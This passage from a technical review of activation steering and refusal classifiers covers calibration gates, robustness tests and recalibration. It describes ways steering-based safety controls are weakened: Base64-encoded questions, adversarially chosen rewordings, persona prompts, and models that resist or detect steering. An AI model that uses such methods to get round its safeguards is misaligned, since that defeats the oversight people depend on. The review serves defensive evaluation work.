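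Ding and colleagues measure this score on several calibration datasets at every candidate strength, then choose the strength where a fixed quantile of the scores is highest. A low quantile favours strengths that work on nearly every dataset. Suppose the scores on four datasets are 0.60, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75 at a strength of 1, and 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 at a strength of 2. The average is higher at 2, but the 25th percentile is higher at 1 (0.675 against 0.625) because the stronger setting works badly on one dataset.

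If several steering strengths score about equally well, the rule selects one in a stable region of the response curve over one at an isolated peak. This makes sense in a deployed system, where a small change in the prompt or the model could move the response off a narrow peak. The rule still selects an isolated peak if it scores clearly higher.

The rule gave a strength of 1 for the difference of averages in all four models, from a grid of −2 to 2. For the other methods, the grid ran from −2 to 24, and the rule gave 20 in three models and 2 in Gemma 7B.

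The chosen setting then faces three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Control | Target probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15. Accuracy up by at least 0.05. Variance between inputs of at most 0.020 |
| 2. Capability | Accuracy on general tests down by at most 0.02 |
| 3. Robustness | At least 80% of the target probability remains under the worst change to the prompts |

This procedure maximises control first and checks capability afterwards. The classifier-based vector failed the capability gate for refusal in all four models, but this does not rule out an acceptable strength for the method. In the smaller Llama model, it lowered general accuracy by 0.11 at a strength of 20. A strength of 10 might have kept most of the control with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but the procedure does not weigh control against capability when selecting a strength. A developer who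 needs to preserve capability should apply a capability limit during the search as well as testing for it at the end.

### Results under changed prompts

Ding and colleagues compare the gates on refusal, with two of the four methods.

| Model | Vector | Unsteered | Steered | Share kept under worst change | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Difference of averages | 0.65 | 0.77 | 66% | 2 |
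| Llama 2 7B Chat | Classifier | 0.65 | 0.77 | 66% | None |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Difference of averages | 0.67 | 0.75 | 64% | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Classifier | 0.67 | 0.75 | 65% | None |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Difference of averages | 0.62 | 0.66 | 76% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 0.62 | 0.65 | 75% | None |
| Gemma 7B | Difference of averages | 0.42 | 0.58 | 83% | 2 and 3 |
| Gemma 7B | Classifier | 0.42 | 0.64 | 72% | None |

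No setting passed the control gate. In the Llama and Qwen models, steering raised the target probability by 0.12 or less, short of the required 0.15. In Gemma, the gain exceeded 0.15, but the starting probability was so low that the result stayed below the required 0.70. For a product, the absolute probability matters more than the gain, but the gate would fail any model with an unsteered probability above 0.85, because its probability could not rise by another 0.15.

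The only pass at the robustness gate is misleading, because the gate measures the share of the score that remains, which makes it easier to pass with weak steering. The largest losses mostly came from writing the questions in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. With the difference-of-averages vector, the target probability fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all four models, about the level of guessing between two options. Gemma passed, keeping 83% of its score, because it had started at only 0.58. The smaller Llama model fell to a slightly higher level, 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77.

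The models may also have failed to read the encoded questions. If an unsteered model also scores about 0.5 on them, the fall suggests a reading problem rather than fragile steering. In the larger Llama model, the classifier-based vector moved the activations in a more consistent direction on encoded questions than on ordinary ones, but the target probability still collapsed. Checking that the activations have moved is therefore not enough to confirm that steering works.

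Milder changes had mixed effects. With the difference-of-averages vector, a prompt that cast the model as a test subject raised the target probability from 0.75 to 0.86 in the larger Llama model but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61 in Qwen. Relabelling the options from letters to numbers changed it by at most 0.05. An instruction to follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the side of humans, lowered the target probability by 0.10 to 0.14 in three of the four models. This last result is the most relevant to a developer who plans to change a system prompt.

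Building the vectors from a tenth of the usual data changed the refusal scores by at most 0.03 with either method in the table. With the full data, the refusal accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions, so small differences may be noise. The hallucination results for the smaller Llama model are less reliable because they are identical to its results on another behaviour for every method, which looks like a copying error.

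### Rewordings chosen to break steering

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, changed the wording of yes-or-no questions while trying to preserve their meaning. They tested four ways of building steering vectors on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using six personas. Three programs searched for word or character substitutions that made the steered model least likely to give the intended answer.

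Before the rewording, the steered models usually gave the intended answer a probability of about 0.6 to 0.9. Afterwards, the average was around 0.25 or lower. Much of this fall has little to do with steering. For the conscientiousness persona in Llama 3.2 3B, the probability was 0.73 without steering and 0.77 with the difference-of-averages vector, and the rewording lowered it to 0.26. Steering had added only 0.04, so the rewording must have overturned the model's own answer. The search also stopped once the probability fell below 0.3, which partly explains why so many results are close to 0.25.

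A better measure is whether steering still makes the intended answer more likely when the steered and unsteered models are given the same reworded question. This measure fell by up to 64%. Steering also had a weaker effect on nearly every reworded question, although that criterion counts even a tiny reduction as a failure.

When Le and Le reran an automatic layer-selection method on reworded training examples, the best layer moved by up to 17 positions. A developer who rebuilds a vector from new examples should therefore check the layer again before reusing the old strength.

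These results are a worst case, because the programs kept searching until steering failed. Ordinary users rephrase questions without looking for the wording that most weakens steering. For an acceptance test, the developer could collect several natural phrasings of each request, including some with typing errors, and measure how often the wording changes whether the model refuses. The adversarial results matter more if steering is the main safeguard against people trying to defeat it.

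### Whether newer models will resist steering

The online post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of useful steering strengths will shrink as models improve. Weak steering may fail because a capable model detects that its text is going wrong and corrects it. Strong steering will still ruin the output. If the minimum effective strength rises faster than the strength that ruins the output, no useful strength will remain.

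One experiment tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by steering them towards a false answer. The question was what type of bird a caracara is, and the correct answer is a falcon. A vector made from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" pushed the models towards "owl", while five short programming questions measured the damage to their abilities. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths that left their programming skills mostly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two further questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that worked without much damage also narrowed as model size increased.

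This is weak evidence about steering in general. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and five programming questions can show damage only in steps of 20 percentage points. The author thinks that steering a model towards a specific false fact is unusually hard, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly. Making a model more likely to refuse does not require it to contradict a fact it has stored. One reader recommended steering more layers, and reported no clear limit with a different kind of steering in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. Another reader argued that steering methods could become more sophisticated as models grow. The author replied that safety would then depend on continually finding better methods, which is worse than having one that lasts.

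Larger models can still respond strongly to steering, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the honesty study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's study of emotion vectors. But neither result shows how the useful range changes between model generations.

Models may also learn to recognise when they are being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studies this by adding a concept's vector at the last token of a prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, current models can detect steering only weakly, but training can easily make them better at it.

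Recovery also means that a developer should score complete answers, because a test of only the opening words will count a success when a model starts to refuse and then complies. The developer should also compare the safe range with the previous model's. A narrower range is an early warning that the method may not last.

### When to recalibrate

An operating point depends on how the model's activations respond to the steering vector. A threshold depends on the scores that harmful and harmless requests receive, how common each kind of request is, and how serious each kind of error is. A change in any of these can make the old setting wrong.

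| Change | What may shift | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The activations, and so the vector, the probe and the size of the push | The whole calibration, including building the vector and the probe |
| Lower numerical precision | Ability without steering, and slightly the activations | Capability tests, then failure rates at and around the operating point |
| New system prompt | Activations throughout the answer, and instructions that compete with steering | Flag rates, refusals and over-refusals at the current setting |
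| New language | The scores and the effect of the vector | A separate acceptance test in that language |
| New user population | The share of harmful requests and the kinds of harmless ones | The choice of threshold, and over-refusal on the new mix |

New weights require the most work. A probe trained on one model's activations is not guaranteed to measure the same thing in another's, even if the two models behave alike. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their probe experiments, but the production probe uses those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that reads only text can be reused more easily, but its error rates still need checking because a new model writes different answers.

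Running a model at lower precision may require less retesting than other changes, since Bhandari and Wade found that collapse points were nearly unchanged in compressed models. If a short set of checks gives the same results as before, the developer can reasonably keep the existing setting.

Translating the calibration prompts is a first step for a new language, but Ding and colleagues report that translating questions from English to Chinese can weaken the control and make it less consistent. If some users will mix languages, the test should include mixed-language requests.

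A new user population can change the error rate even if the model stays the same. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.76%. If a company of security engineers joins the service and that share rises to 20%, the rate rises to 1.9%. The developer could then raise the threshold, improve the probe's accuracy on security questions, or set a different threshold for that customer.

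Between planned changes, the developer can watch the flag rate. If the classifier normally flags 0.05% of requests, a day with 100,000 requests should produce about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce 80 flags in a day. The increase could mean that there are more attacks or that a new kind of harmless request is triggering the classifier, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests before moving the threshold.

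Missed requests don't appear in the flag rate. If the classifier misses 10 harmful requests in a million, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one. Running a stored set of harmful prompts through the live system every week is much easier. It can reveal a drop in detection of familiar kinds of request, and the developer can add new kinds of prompt to the set as they appear.

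The weekly run should cover every route into the model, because a threshold has no effect on traffic that bypasses the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A few test prompts sent through them would have revealed the gap, which was undetectable from error rates on the protected traffic.
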